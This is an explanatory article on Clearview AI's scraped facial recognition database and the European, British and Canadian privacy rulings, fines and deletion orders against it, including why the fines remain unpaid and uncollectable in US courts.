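# Clearview AI and the privacy regulators: what became of the fines and deletion orders

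## What did Clearview AI build, and how could regulators abroad claim power over it?

Clearview AI is an American company that sells police forces and government agencies a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back other photographs of what looks like the same person, each with a link to the web page it came from. To build it, the company copied billions of pictures from public websites without asking the people in them. From 2021 onward, privacy regulators on three continents ruled that this broke their laws, and several ordered Clearview to stop and to delete what it held on their residents. Clearview has argued since then, with little change, that their laws do not bind it because it has no office and no customers in those places.

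Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded the business in 2017, and it took the name Clearview AI in 2019. It is a Delaware corporation based in New York, with its servers in Virginia. The fullest public account of its system is in the First-tier Tribunal's judgment in *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). This British tribunal hears appeals against the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner (ICO). Its findings of fact deserve a little caution because they rest largely on the testimony of Clearview's general counsel, Thomas Mulcaire, a lawyer with no qualifications in IT, and the ICO called no witness of its own. The Upper Tribunal, a higher court, overturned the decision on the law in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) but kept the findings of fact, with a reservation.

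### From a web page to a match

Clearview first collects images using crawlers, programs that visit public web pages and copy the images they find. Most of the images come from a general crawler that Clearview runs itself. Other crawlers each target a single site that hosts many images, and outside contractors supply more. Website owners can use a file, usually called robots.txt, to tell crawlers to stay away. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's general crawler obeys such files but the contractors' single-site crawlers ignore them. None of the crawlers gets past a password. The collection has no images from Snapchat or TikTok, for technical reasons.

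The crawler saves each picture with the web address it came from and any attached text. If the source is a social media profile, it also saves a link to the profile, the account name and the owner's description. Some image files also contain the location where the photo was taken, but social media sites usually remove this on upload. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that 2% of its images had location data. Ton-That had said 10% in 2020, without running a search to check. Software then discards pictures without faces. Before 2022 the company kept them but did not use them.

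Next, a machine-learning algorithm turns each face into a face vector, a long list of numbers that work as coordinates. Two pictures of the same person should be close together, and pictures of strangers far apart. A Clearview engineer named Liu told the trade publication Biometric Update that the numbers are abstract and correspond to no particular part of the face. Journalists often describe them instead as facial measurements, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the jaw, as Vlačihová does in *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article of June 2026. To compare two faces, the software can compute the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which gets closer to 1 as their directions become more similar. Doing that for every stored face would take too long, so the system sorts similar vectors into groups that Liu calls "buckets" and searches only those likely to contain a match.

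A search runs the same steps on the customer's picture, which Clearview calls the probe image. The software computes its vector, finds the stored vectors that are close enough to it, and shows up to 120 matching photographs as thumbnails, in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. The results don't include a percentage or a statement that the photographs show the same person. If no stored vector is close enough, the customer gets no results. Clicking a thumbnail opens the stored picture and its source address, which the customer can follow to the original page. Clearview keeps the probe image and the time of the search, although its employees cannot view the image.

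Most of the information is on the original pages. The First-tier Tribunal used sample searches to list what an investigator might learn from them: the person's name, partner, children, associates, job and whereabouts, whether they smoke or drink, and whether the police have ever arrested them. A human customer, not the software, reads the pages and draws these conclusions. Much of the later legal argument depends on that division of labour, which may not last. Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, relaying reporting by WIRED, describes a Clearview prototype called InquiryIQ, an AI assistant that takes a face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses and associates. Clearview says it is still testing the tool and has not released it to police.

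### Seventy billion pictures

The public learned of all this on 18 January 2020, when the reporter Kashmir Hill published "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It" in The New York Times. According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement* (2020), the database then held more than three billion images, which Clearview claimed to have scraped from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites.

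Every later figure also comes from the company. It announced 20 billion images in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Ton-That told the BBC in 2023 that the total had passed 30 billion, which Engadget's *Clearview CEO claims company's database of scraped images is now 30 billion* reported as his claim. The figure was 40 billion by November 2023. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* put it at 50 billion by June 2024. Clearview AI changed the figure on its web page to 60 billion in May 2025. The latest figure is "70+ billion", from the company profile on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page as of November 2026.

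No outsider has counted the images, but Clearview's figures are consistent with one another and suggest that growth has slowed. Growing from 40 to 50 billion images took about seven months. Growing from 60 to 70 billion took at least nine, since a contract announcement of February 2026 still gave the figure as 60 billion. Clearview had expected much faster growth. *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the company told investors in early 2022 that it could have 100 billion images within a year, enough that "almost everyone in the world will be identifiable".

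These are counts of pictures, and one person may appear in hundreds of them. ID Tech reported in 2022 that the company did not know how many individuals were in its database. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Justice Iyer (2026) wrote that the database covered about three billion individuals in 2017, but that is almost certainly the 2020 figure for images.

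In February 2020 hackers stole Clearview's client list, which included 2,200 law enforcement agencies, among them US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), as well as Walmart and the National Basketball Association, according to Fortune (2020). A year later BuzzFeed News found that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 American agencies had run searches, often without their superiors knowing; IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) summarises the findings. Clearview decided in May 2020 to stop serving everyone except government agencies and their contractors. By its own count it had 3,100 law enforcement clients in the United States in 2022, and ID Tech's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) lists the border agency as a new customer alongside ICE, whose contract is worth $9.2 million. The British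 tribunal found clients in Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, but no current ones in the EU or the UK.

### Why a public photograph can still be protected

Clearview's first defence is that it gathers only what anyone can see. Its lawyers at Tor Ekeland Law told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the dataset resembles Google's, only smaller, and that the company does not use it to profile or track people. That argument is strong under much of American law. It is weaker in Europe, where personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, published or not. This includes a photograph of a recognisable face and the profile link stored with it. Canadian privacy statutes use the term "personal information", and in the British Columbia case Clearview did not dispute that the term covered its facial data.

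The face vector belongs to a more strictly regulated category. Vlačihová explains that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only once software extracts the numbers that allow identification. Article 9 of the regulation forbids using such data to identify people unless one of ten exceptions applies.

The exception that sounds most helpful to Clearview covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, which sets out the complaints that the London campaign group and its allies filed in May 2021, denies that the exception applies. Many of the pictures come from friends, employers and newspapers rather than the people in them. Someone who posts a holiday snapshot has published the picture, but not the vector that Clearview later computes from it. Creating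 that vector also makes Clearview less comparable to Google.

Unless an exception applies, the biometric part of the system is unlawful, whatever else Clearview can show. Even ordinary personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6. Clearview never asked for consent, so the only basis it could claim is its "legitimate interests", which a regulator must weigh against the interests of the people affected. In weighing them, France's regulator, the CNIL, reasoned that people who post a picture of themselves do not reasonably expect a company to build it into a facial recognition system for the police.

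Other countries reach a similar result with different wording. British Columbia's statute exempts publicly available information only if it comes from listed sources, such as "a magazine, book or newspaper in printed or electronic form". The provincial commissioner decided that the material Clearview had scraped from social media fell outside the list, and Iyer found that reading reasonable.

### How a European law reaches a company in New York

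All of this matters only if the law applies to Clearview in the first place. Article 3 of the GDPR settles its territorial scope. A company with an establishment in the EU, meaning a stable office or branch, must follow the regulation in that office's activities wherever its computers stand. Clearview has none. For companies like it there is Article 3(2), which covers the handling of data about people who are in the Union if it is related to either of two things:

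- (a) offering those people goods or services, whether or not they pay;
- (b) monitoring their behaviour, "as far as their behaviour takes place within the Union".

Neither test depends on nationality. The first is of little use here because Clearview sells to the police and offers nothing to the people in the photographs. Regulators' claims therefore depend mainly on the monitoring test, and the ICO relied on that test alone, under the near-identical article in the UK's version of the GDPR.

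Clearview says its face search does not monitor anybody's behaviour, and was still saying so in the autumn of 2026, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This argument has some merit. The crawlers don't follow particular people, and they may reach a new picture late or never. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, also accepts that not all online data collection is monitoring and that the company's purpose matters. But a single search can pull together years of somebody's life from scattered pages, and Clearview has offered an alert that notifies a customer when a new picture of a given face arrives, though few customers use it.

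The regulation's wording helps the regulators because the data handling need only be "related to" monitoring, which leaves room for monitoring by Clearview's customers. The preamble (Recital 24) also mentions "potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques, so the profile need not exist yet. British tribunals have twice read the test in the ICO's favour, and Clearview has permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

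Clearview's second objection concerns material scope, the kinds of activity the GDPR covers. The regulation excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and the company argues that work for foreign police and security agencies should also be excluded.

A company whose main EU office is in Dublin deals chiefly with the Irish regulator on cross-border matters, an arrangement lawyers call the one-stop shop. Clearview has no European office, so any national authority may act for the people on its own territory. Privacy International and its allies therefore filed separately in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. Each EU authority can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but its orders don't protect people in other countries. Article 27 requires a foreign company like Clearview to appoint a representative in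 the EU to deal with regulators. Vlačihová writes that Clearview has not done so, which makes it harder even to deliver documents to the company. Appointing a representative would not have given Clearview access to the one-stop shop, which requires an establishment in the EU.

### Recommendations, orders, fines and penalties

Regulators can issue recommendations, orders and fines, and saying that Clearview "ignored" a ruling means something different for each. News reports tend to conflate them. A recommendation is not binding. Canada's federal commissioner and three provincial commissioners issued recommendations in February 2021, and the provincial commissioners later issued orders. An order is binding and can require a company to stop collecting data and delete what it has. A fine punishes a past breach, and a company that receives both must obey the order and pay the fine. In Britain,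 the ICO issued an order and a fine as separate notices on the same day.

A periodic penalty is a further sum that grows for as long as a company disobeys an order. Sources differ on why France penalised Clearview a second time. *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024), a news agency report in Fortune, says France penalised the company again in 2023 for failing to pay its first fine. Privacy International says the extra €5.2 million was for failing to comply with the order to stop and delete, which is what a periodic penalty is for.

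### "No clients or premises"

After France fined Clearview in 2022, Ton-That said the company had no customers or offices in France and was not subject to the EU's privacy rules, according to Fortune. Clearview made the same argument in its British appeal, saying it was a foreign company serving "foreign clients, using foreign IP addresses", in support of foreign governments.

This is mostly accurate about the present but less so about the past, since Clearview gave British police and government bodies trial access in 2019 and 2020 and marketed itself in Canada until it withdrew in the summer of 2020. The legal conclusion is weaker than the facts. Article 3(2) exists for companies with no premises in the EU, and having no clients there addresses test (a) but not test (b). The lack of an office does make fines harder to collect, because even a regulator that wins every argument about scope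 has nobody local to serve and no local assets to seize if the company does not pay.

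## What did European Union regulators order, and what did Clearview do in response?

Between 2021 and 2024, six data protection authorities in the European Union, in Hamburg, Italy, Greece, France, Austria and the Netherlands, ruled against Clearview itself. Four of them imposed fines in the millions, which come to €95.7 million together with a French penalty for failing to comply. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia. No payment has come to light since. The company also seems never to have challenged any of these decisions in court, although it did appeal in Britain. It answered the regulators' letters in the early cases, sometimes at length, but stopped towards the end of 2021.

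### Hamburg: one man's face vector

Matthias Marx asked Clearview what it held on him, and it sent back two pictures of him. He then complained to the data protection authority in Hamburg, one of Germany's state regulators. According to EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, the authority first rejected his complaint because it thought the GDPR did not apply, then took up the case after further submissions. The Austrian privacy group noyb offered its support. In May 2020 Clearview sent Marx a second, unrequested set of results. It also included eight photographs of other people, and suggested that the company had kept his search photograph after promising to delete it.

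That August the authority ordered Clearview to answer 17 questions, under threat of penalties, and Clearview replied in September. In January 2021 the authority opened formal proceedings to make the company delete Marx's face vector. According to a statement on the website LadySilvia, apparently written by noyb, the deadline was 12 February 2021 and Clearview could still comment on the order, so it was closer to a draft than a final ruling. The order did not cover the photographs of Marx that Clearview had collected. This made it a weak remedy even for Marx, because Clearview's software could compute the vector again from those photographs.

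Clearview told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data. This could be consistent with the company's legal position, though Solomon calls it an apparent contradiction. Clearview made a similar offer in Italy in 2021 while denying that it had any obligation to do so.

### Italy: the fullest defence Clearview gave

The Italian regulator, the Garante, opened its inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about Clearview. During 2021 it also received four individual complaints and warnings from two campaign groups. Three of the complainants had asked Clearview for their data and received reports with three, thirteen and nine pictures, according to the Garante's ruling of 10 February 2022, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI*. Those reports later counted against the company because they proved that its database included people in Italy.

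In letters of March, June and November 2021, Clearview argued that it offered nothing in the EU, because it had closed its few European trial accounts in March 2020 and now blocked European internet addresses. It also denied monitoring anybody. It said monitoring means watching a person over a period of time, whereas its product, like Google, shows what is on the web at the moment of the search. If a police officer then drew conclusions about the person in the picture, Clearview argued, the police were responsible for that use of the data. It pointed out that the Swedish and Finnish regulators had brought cases against their own police forces but not against the company.

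The snapshot comparison is the weakest part of Clearview's argument. The Garante found that a picture stays in Clearview's database after its owner deletes the original or makes it private, so a search can return pictures that are no longer on the web. It added that ordinary search engines, unlike Clearview, don't turn the faces they index into biometric templates. It also cited Clearview's patent application, which describes retrieving personal information about the matched person and sending it to the user's device. This suggests that the tool does more than find pictures.

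The Garante went further and held that Clearview had also offered services in the Union, at least until it closed the trial accounts. This finding is weaker because the accounts went to government agencies, not to the people in the photographs. Evidence for it came from Clearview's privacy policy, which used to tell European residents that they could complain to their national authority and described the company's security as consistent with the GDPR. From 20 March 2021 Clearview removed every reference to the regulation. The Garante had sent its first letter eleven days earlier, and Clearview answered it five days later.

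The Garante found breaches of eight articles. These cover the general principles of lawful, transparent and limited use (Article 5), the need for a legal basis (Article 6), the use of biometric data (Article 9), the duties to inform people and help them exercise their rights (Articles 12 to 14), the right to see one's own data (Article 15) and the duty to appoint an EU representative (Article 27). The Garante dropped a ninth charge, about automated decisions, for lack of evidence.

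The fine came to €20 million:

- €3.8 million for each of Articles 5, 6 and 9, or €11.4 million;
- €2 million for each of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 15, or €8 million;
- €600,000 for Article 27.

The Garante set the total fine at the regulation's fixed ceiling because it had no figures for Clearview's turnover. It also banned Clearview from scraping more images of people in Italy or processing their data in any other way, and ordered it to delete the data it already had. The order set no separate deadline for the deletion. Clearview had 30 days from notification to report what it had done and to appoint a representative, and as a foreign company it had 60 days to appeal. Under Italian law, it could also close the case by obeying the orders and paying a reduced fine of €10 million within 60 days.

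Clearview had already offered in June 2021 to delete the pictures and links of two complainants as a gesture of goodwill, without accepting Italian jurisdiction. In November it offered to make two people unsearchable and asked whether this might help settle the cases, since it would cost money. The company was willing to remove individuals who complained, but it would not accept an order covering everyone in a country.

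### Greece: a fine for show

The Greek case began in March 2021, when Marina Zacharopoulou, a member of the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, asked Clearview what data it held on her. According to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*, Clearview acknowledged the request. She was not satisfied with the company's handling of it, and in May Homo Digitalis complained on her behalf, as part of the joint action with Privacy International, noyb and the Italian Hermes Center. The EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* records that the group also asked the Greek authority to examine Clearview's practices as a whole.

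On 13 July 2022, Greece's data protection authority, the Hellenic DPA, fined Clearview €20 million for breaching GDPR Articles 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 15 and 27. Italy's regulator had cited the same articles plus Article 13. The Greek authority also ordered Clearview to give Zacharopoulou her data, stop collecting and processing the data of people in Greece for its face search, and delete what it already held on them (Hellenic DPA, *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc*). According to Homo Digitalis (2022), the deletion was due immediately. The authority's previous record fine, €9.25 million against a telecommunications group, was less than half as large.

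Greek officials did not expect Clearview to pay. Two sources told Solomon that the authority had considered a formal reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight. "It's the strategy of name and shame," said one official, speaking anonymously. If that account is right, non-payment is a poor measure of whether the decision achieved its aim. It is still a strange use of fines, which the GDPR requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", because a company has little reason to pay if it knows the regulator doesn't expect it to. According to the Greek authorities, Clearview did not respond at any stage of the proceedings.

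### France: how the company went quiet

The French regulator, the CNIL, received several complaints between May and December 2020 from people who had trouble getting Clearview to provide or erase their data. One woman, acting through a third party, needed seven letters and more than four months to get an answer. Clearview asked for her identity document although she had already supplied a photograph, then sent only her search results and a link to its privacy policy. It never answered her request for erasure. Privacy International also filed a complaint in May 2021.

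The CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) recounts that Clearview gave a very incomplete reply to a first questionnaire in November 2020, leaving out the legal basis for its database. On 26 November 2021, fifteen days after Clearview had sent its last long defence to the Italian regulator, the CNIL's chair ordered it to comply with the GDPR within two months. Clearview did not answer the order or the reminders of March and April 2022, and it sent no comments on the report that the CNIL's investigator completed that July. No one represented it at the hearing on 13 October 2022, although the CNIL had summoned it by a letter that was signed for on delivery.

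The committee therefore decided the question of territorial scope with only one side present. It reasoned that a list of search results, with the pictures and the pages they came from, amounts to a profile of a person's behaviour. It counted posting a photograph as behaviour because it reflects a choice about how much of one's life to expose. A customer who repeats the search later can see how the profile has changed. The committee also held that the words "related to" monitoring cover Clearview even if the company's purpose is only to identify people.

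The last step of the argument is the strongest. The point about posting photographs doesn't apply to pictures that a friend or a newspaper put online, and calling a single search "monitoring" uses the word very broadly. A court might have accepted the argument anyway, as British tribunals later accepted a similar one, but no French court seems to have ruled on it. Clearview had four months to appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and there is no sign that it did.

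The committee found breaches of Article 6, Articles 12 and 15 on access, Article 17 on erasure and Article 31, which requires companies to cooperate with regulators. Unlike the Italian and Greek regulators, it did not find a separate breach of Article 9, but it treated the biometric data as a reason for a heavier fine. The fine was again €20 million, the fixed maximum. The alternative maximum, 4% of annual turnover, is higher only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Clearview had refused to disclose its turnover, but the committee noted press reports that valued the company at €130 million in early 2021. At that valuation, the French fine alone was about 15% of the company's value.

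### From €100,000 a day to €5.2 million

Unlike the Italian and Greek regulators, the CNIL also attached a periodic penalty to its order, at the highest rate French law allows. It ordered Clearview to stop collecting and processing the data of people on French territory without legal grounds, and to delete the data it held on them after answering any open access requests. Clearview had two months from receiving the decision to comply and send proof. After that, it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay.

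The dates can be worked out roughly. The CNIL announced the decision on 20 October 2022. If Clearview received it that day, the two months ended on 20 December. On 13 April 2023 the committee concluded that it had received no proof of compliance and set the amount due at €5.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The sum is easy to take apart:

€5,200,000 ÷ €100,000 per day = 52 days

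A TechCrunch report, reposted by technews-flow (2023), includes the same calculation. But 52 days after 20 December was only 10 February. By 13 April about 114 days had passed, which at the full rate would have come to €11.4 million. The EDPB's notice has no explanation for the difference. The committee may have counted only up to the date its staff prepared the case, or chosen to claim less than it could.

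Two common descriptions of this penalty are slightly wrong. The €100,000 a day was part of the October 2022 order, but Privacy International ties it to the 2021 order, which carried no daily penalty. Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria* reported that the fines came to €5.2 million "at the moment", which gave the impression that they were still growing. A daily penalty becomes a debt when the committee calculates it and demands payment, and the CNIL doesn't appear to have done that a second time. If it had kept charging the full rate until the start of December 2026, the total would be about €145 million, more than all the EU fines combined. The fact that it didn't suggests that it saw little use in a larger penalty.

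As a further sanction, the CNIL made its decision public, but it undertook to remove Clearview's name from the published text after two years.

### Austria: illegal, but no fine

The Austrian authority ruled on 10 May 2023, the day the CNIL announced its €5.2 million penalty. The complainant had learned from an access request that Clearview was processing his image, according to a copy of the official summary on the site PogoWasRight. The authority agreed with the other regulators on the law. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) lists breaches of Articles 5, 6, 9 and 27, and orders to erase the complainant's data and name an EU representative. The authority did not fine Clearview or order it to delete or stop collecting data on anyone else in Austria.

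It is not clear why the authority did not impose a fine. The most likely explanation is that a complaint in Austria leads to a ruling on the rights of the person who made it, while a fine requires separate penal proceedings against the company. That would also explain the narrow deletion order, but not why the authority, after finding that the database had no lawful basis, didn't open a broader case of its own, as the Garante had.

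Noyb, which published the decision, made roughly that criticism. IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* quotes Noyb's lawyer Felix Mikolasch, who said the complainant's case was probably the same as everyone else's in Austria. He added that the authority seemed to treat what Clearview does as unlawful only when somebody files a complaint. The objection is legally sound, because nothing in the authority's reasoning was specific to this man. Biometric Update's headline about a "regulatory friend" went too far, because the authority had just declared the company's conduct illegal.

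A fine might not have changed anything. Greece had imposed the maximum fine and a nationwide ban ten months earlier, with no visible effect. Austria's regulator at least ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's data, which the company had shown itself willing to do elsewhere, but it isn't publicly known whether Clearview complied. Noyb told Solomon two years after the Austrian order that regulators must back their decisions with measures "that are effectively enforced", and it has since filed a criminal complaint.

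### The Netherlands: the largest fine, and no objection

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was the last to act and knew of the earlier failures. It opened its investigation on 6 March 2023 after complaints from people in the database, and on 20 June it sent Clearview its report and warned that it intended to act. These dates come from JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). The AP issued its decision on 16 May 2024 and made it public on 3 September.

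The AP found breaches similar to those in earlier decisions: Clearview had no legal basis for its processing, used biometric data unlawfully, did not tell people what it was doing, left two access requests unanswered, made access difficult for others, and had no EU representative. The AP's view of the company's state of mind was new. According to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the AP concluded that Clearview had knowingly carried on after sanctions from other EU regulators, and took this as a sign of intent. The earlier decisions had not led Clearview to pay fines or delete data, but they helped to justify a heavier fine in this case.

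The AP also rejected Clearview's argument that its processing fell outside the GDPR's material scope. EU law exempts police work from the GDPR, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal in Britain had accepted that Clearview's processing fell outside the regulation because of its clients' activities. The AP read the exemption strictly. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*, it held that a private company which builds and maintains a database for its own business does not become a police force merely because the police are its customers. That seems right for the scraping and the computing of vectors, which happen before any officer uploads a picture, but it is less obvious for the search itself.

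The AP's €30.5 million fine was about 50% larger than each of the other three. Turnover can't explain the difference, because 4% of turnover would reach that sum only if Clearview had annual sales of more than €760 million, several times the press's valuation of the entire company in 2021. The EDPB calls the figure "a total amount" in its summary, which suggests that the AP added up fines for separate breaches. The GDPR allows this when the breaches do not arise from the same or linked processing. The Garante had instead applied a single ceiling of €20 million to all eight articles it cited.

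The Dutch regulator also issued four orders to end the violations. CAIDP's *Dutch Watchdog Fines Clearview AI € 30.5 Mio for Privacy Breach* reports that one told Clearview to stop handling the data of anybody in the Netherlands. Each order carried a penalty for non-compliance, up to a combined maximum of €5.1 million. Once a company reaches that maximum, it faces no further penalty under these orders for continuing to disobey. At the French rate, Clearview would have reached it in 51 days.

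Clearview did not object to the decision. In the Netherlands a company has to file an objection with the authority before it can go to court, so by the time of the announcement Clearview had lost its right to appeal. In a statement to journalists, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, repeated the company's denial that the GDPR applied and called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable" (TNW, 2024).

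The second of those three charges is the hardest to believe. Clearview had the investigation report eleven months before the decision and could have contested the outcome afterwards. It may have feared that taking part would look like accepting Dutch jurisdiction, but it had argued its case in writing three times in Italy while expressly denying jurisdiction, and it could have done the same in the Netherlands. Mulcaire has so far been right to call the decision "unenforceable".

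### What Clearview owes, and why the totals differ

| Country | Fine | Penalty for disobeying the order | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | None imposed | Unpaid; Garante still trying to notify Clearview formally in April 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million | None imposed | Unpaid; collection at a standstill |
| France | €20 million | €5.2 million | Both unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million | Unpaid; right of appeal lost |
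| **Total** | **€90.5 million** | **€5.2 million set, up to €5.1 million more** | |

The fines total €90.5 million. The French penalty brings that to €95.7 million, which is the best figure for what EU regulators have actually imposed. If the Dutch penalties have reached their maximum, the total is €100.8 million. This is presumably the source of Solomon's "roughly €100 million", although Solomon includes Austria among the countries responsible, and Austria imposed no fine.

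Another way to reach nearly the same number is to add Britain's fine, worth about €9 million, to the EU fines and leave out the periodic penalties, which gives €99.5 million. Reports also differ on the Dutch figure. The Paypers gave a total of €35.6 million, which includes penalties that Clearview would owe only if it disobeyed, while heise online's *Clearview* put the fine at €20.5 million, which is €10 million too low.

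The evidence that Clearview has paid nothing is strongest for Greece, where a spokesperson for the authority told Solomon in writing that it could not even register the fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Solomon also found that the French fine was unpaid, and an earlier report in the Dutch trade press, Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024), said the same of the French and Greek fines. The AP refused to release any documents about its dealings with Clearview. An August 2025 update to a company blog post, BABL AI's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, said that the Dutch fine was still unpaid and the extra penalty was accruing, but it is a weak source for both claims.

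Italy and Greece had trouble even notifying Clearview of their decisions. The Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, where, according to an internal document of September 2024, "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy also tried its consulate and received no reply. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that Garante commissioner Guido Scorza said in April 2025 that he was working with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to notify Clearview officially. The Italian deadlines of 30 and 60 days run from notification, so more than three years after the Garante announced its fine, it was still arguable that they had not begun.

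The deletion orders are harder to check than the fines because only Clearview can see what is in its database. Solomon concluded that the company did not appear to have deleted European data, and there is no report of Clearview saying it has, apart from its claim to Hamburg. Solomon's reporters also asked Clearview for the data it held on a colleague based in the EU, the kind of request that had started most of these cases. Clearview did not reply, although it had told the Garante in 2021 that it answered such requests from Europeans voluntarily.

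## Why has nobody collected the European fines?

European regulators have not collected the fines because nobody has found any Clearview assets in the European Union that they could seize, and American courts do not enforce other governments' fines. Regulators and campaigners have looked for several ways around these obstacles but have not yet obtained a payment.

### From the decision to the bank account

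The Dutch fine of €30.5 million got further than the others. To collect it, the AP had to notify Clearview formally, wait for the decision to become final, look for assets inside the EU and, if it found none, ask an American court for help.

A regulator can fail to collect a fine because it cannot formally notify the company. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), a study for the EDPB, explains that international law bars a state's officials from acting on another state's territory without its consent. A consulate can offer a document but cannot make a company accept it, which is how the Greek decision stalled in New York. Italy's state attorneys advised the Garante in 2024 to hire an American law firm, according to Solomon. Clearview plainly knows about the fines, since its executives have discussed them with journalists, but that doesn't count as service. An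 American court would require proof of proper notice before considering anything else.

The Dutch fine seems to be final, because the AP treats Clearview's time for objecting as over. If Clearview were a Dutch company, the state could now seize its property or freeze its bank account. But as far as anyone knows, Clearview has neither in the Netherlands, so the state has no way to collect. Greece's revenue authority told Solomon that it also struggles to collect such fines from companies with no business in the EU unless a bilateral agreement covers them.

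Fines often go unpaid even where the company has assets. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, which can take years. But Google, Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the state has something to seize if it wins. A win in a Dutch court would not give the Dutch regulator any Clearview assets to seize.

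### Why American courts refuse

The American rule dates to *The Antelope* (1825), a case about a captured slave ship, in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public rather than giving a remedy to a person who suffered harm. The New York statute in that case made a company director liable for the company's debts because he had signed a false statement. The court held that this was not penal, since the money went to a creditor.

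A GDPR fine fails that test because the state gets the money, the regulator sets the amount to punish and deter, and the people in Clearview's database receive nothing. European law calls the fine administrative, but Kastlová concludes that American courts would look at the purpose of the payment, and that GDPR fines are "with very high probability effectively unenforceable" in the United States. A European court judgment confirming the fine would meet the same objection.

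State law also gives regulators little help in collecting the fines. No general federal statute governs foreign money judgments, so each state has its own rules. Many have adopted the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, a 2005 model law, and New York, where Clearview is based, did so in 2021. Under the act, a court should normally recognise a foreign money judgment that is final, conclusive and enforceable where it was made, but the act excludes judgments for "a fine or other penalty".

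The act still lets courts recognise an excluded judgment out of comity, the respect that courts of one country show to those of another. A regulator could ask a New York judge to do this, but Kastlová knows of no American court that has enforced a foreign penalty on that basis.

American courts would probably also refuse to enforce the CNIL's periodic penalty of €5.2 million, known in French law as an *astreinte*. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), the Ninth Circuit did allow the enforcement of a €2 million *astreinte* against an American publisher over photographs of Picasso's works, holding that it was not a penalty under California's version of the uniform act. But the publisher owed that money to the private owner of the rights, whereas Clearview owes the French state. *Yahoo! v. LICRA* (2006) is a closer comparison. A French court had threatened Yahoo with a daily penalty unless it kept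 French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and three of the Ninth Circuit's judges thought it very unlikely that any American court would enforce such a penalty.

Regulators may find it easier to collect their investigation costs than their fines. In *Alberta Securities Commission v. Ryckman*, an Arizona court recognised a Canadian regulator's claim for the cost of its investigation, because that was compensation. No European regulator is known to have tried this against Clearview, and the costs would presumably be a small fraction of the fines.

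England's leading textbook on the subject, which Kastlová quotes, gives nearly the same rule for English courts and extends it to "other public law", so none of this is special protection for American companies.

### Compensation could cross the Atlantic

People in Clearview's database may have better prospects than the regulators, because enforcement depends so much on who receives the money. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research group, considered such claims in its *Commentary on the Enforceability in U.S. Courts of Orders and Judgments* (2021). According to a summary by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, *Could Data Subjects or EU Supervisory Authorities Use the US Court System*, an American court might well enforce a European judgment for compensation, even against a company with no European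 office. Kastlová also advises regulators to consider referring complainants to the courts.

The claimant would still have to show that the European court had jurisdiction over Clearview by American standards, which is doubtful because the company does its scraping in Virginia and sells nothing in Europe. Clearview could also object that the judgment conflicts with American public policy, including free speech. Damages for one scraped face are likely to be small, so a case would need many claimants to justify its cost. No such judgment against Clearview is publicly known.

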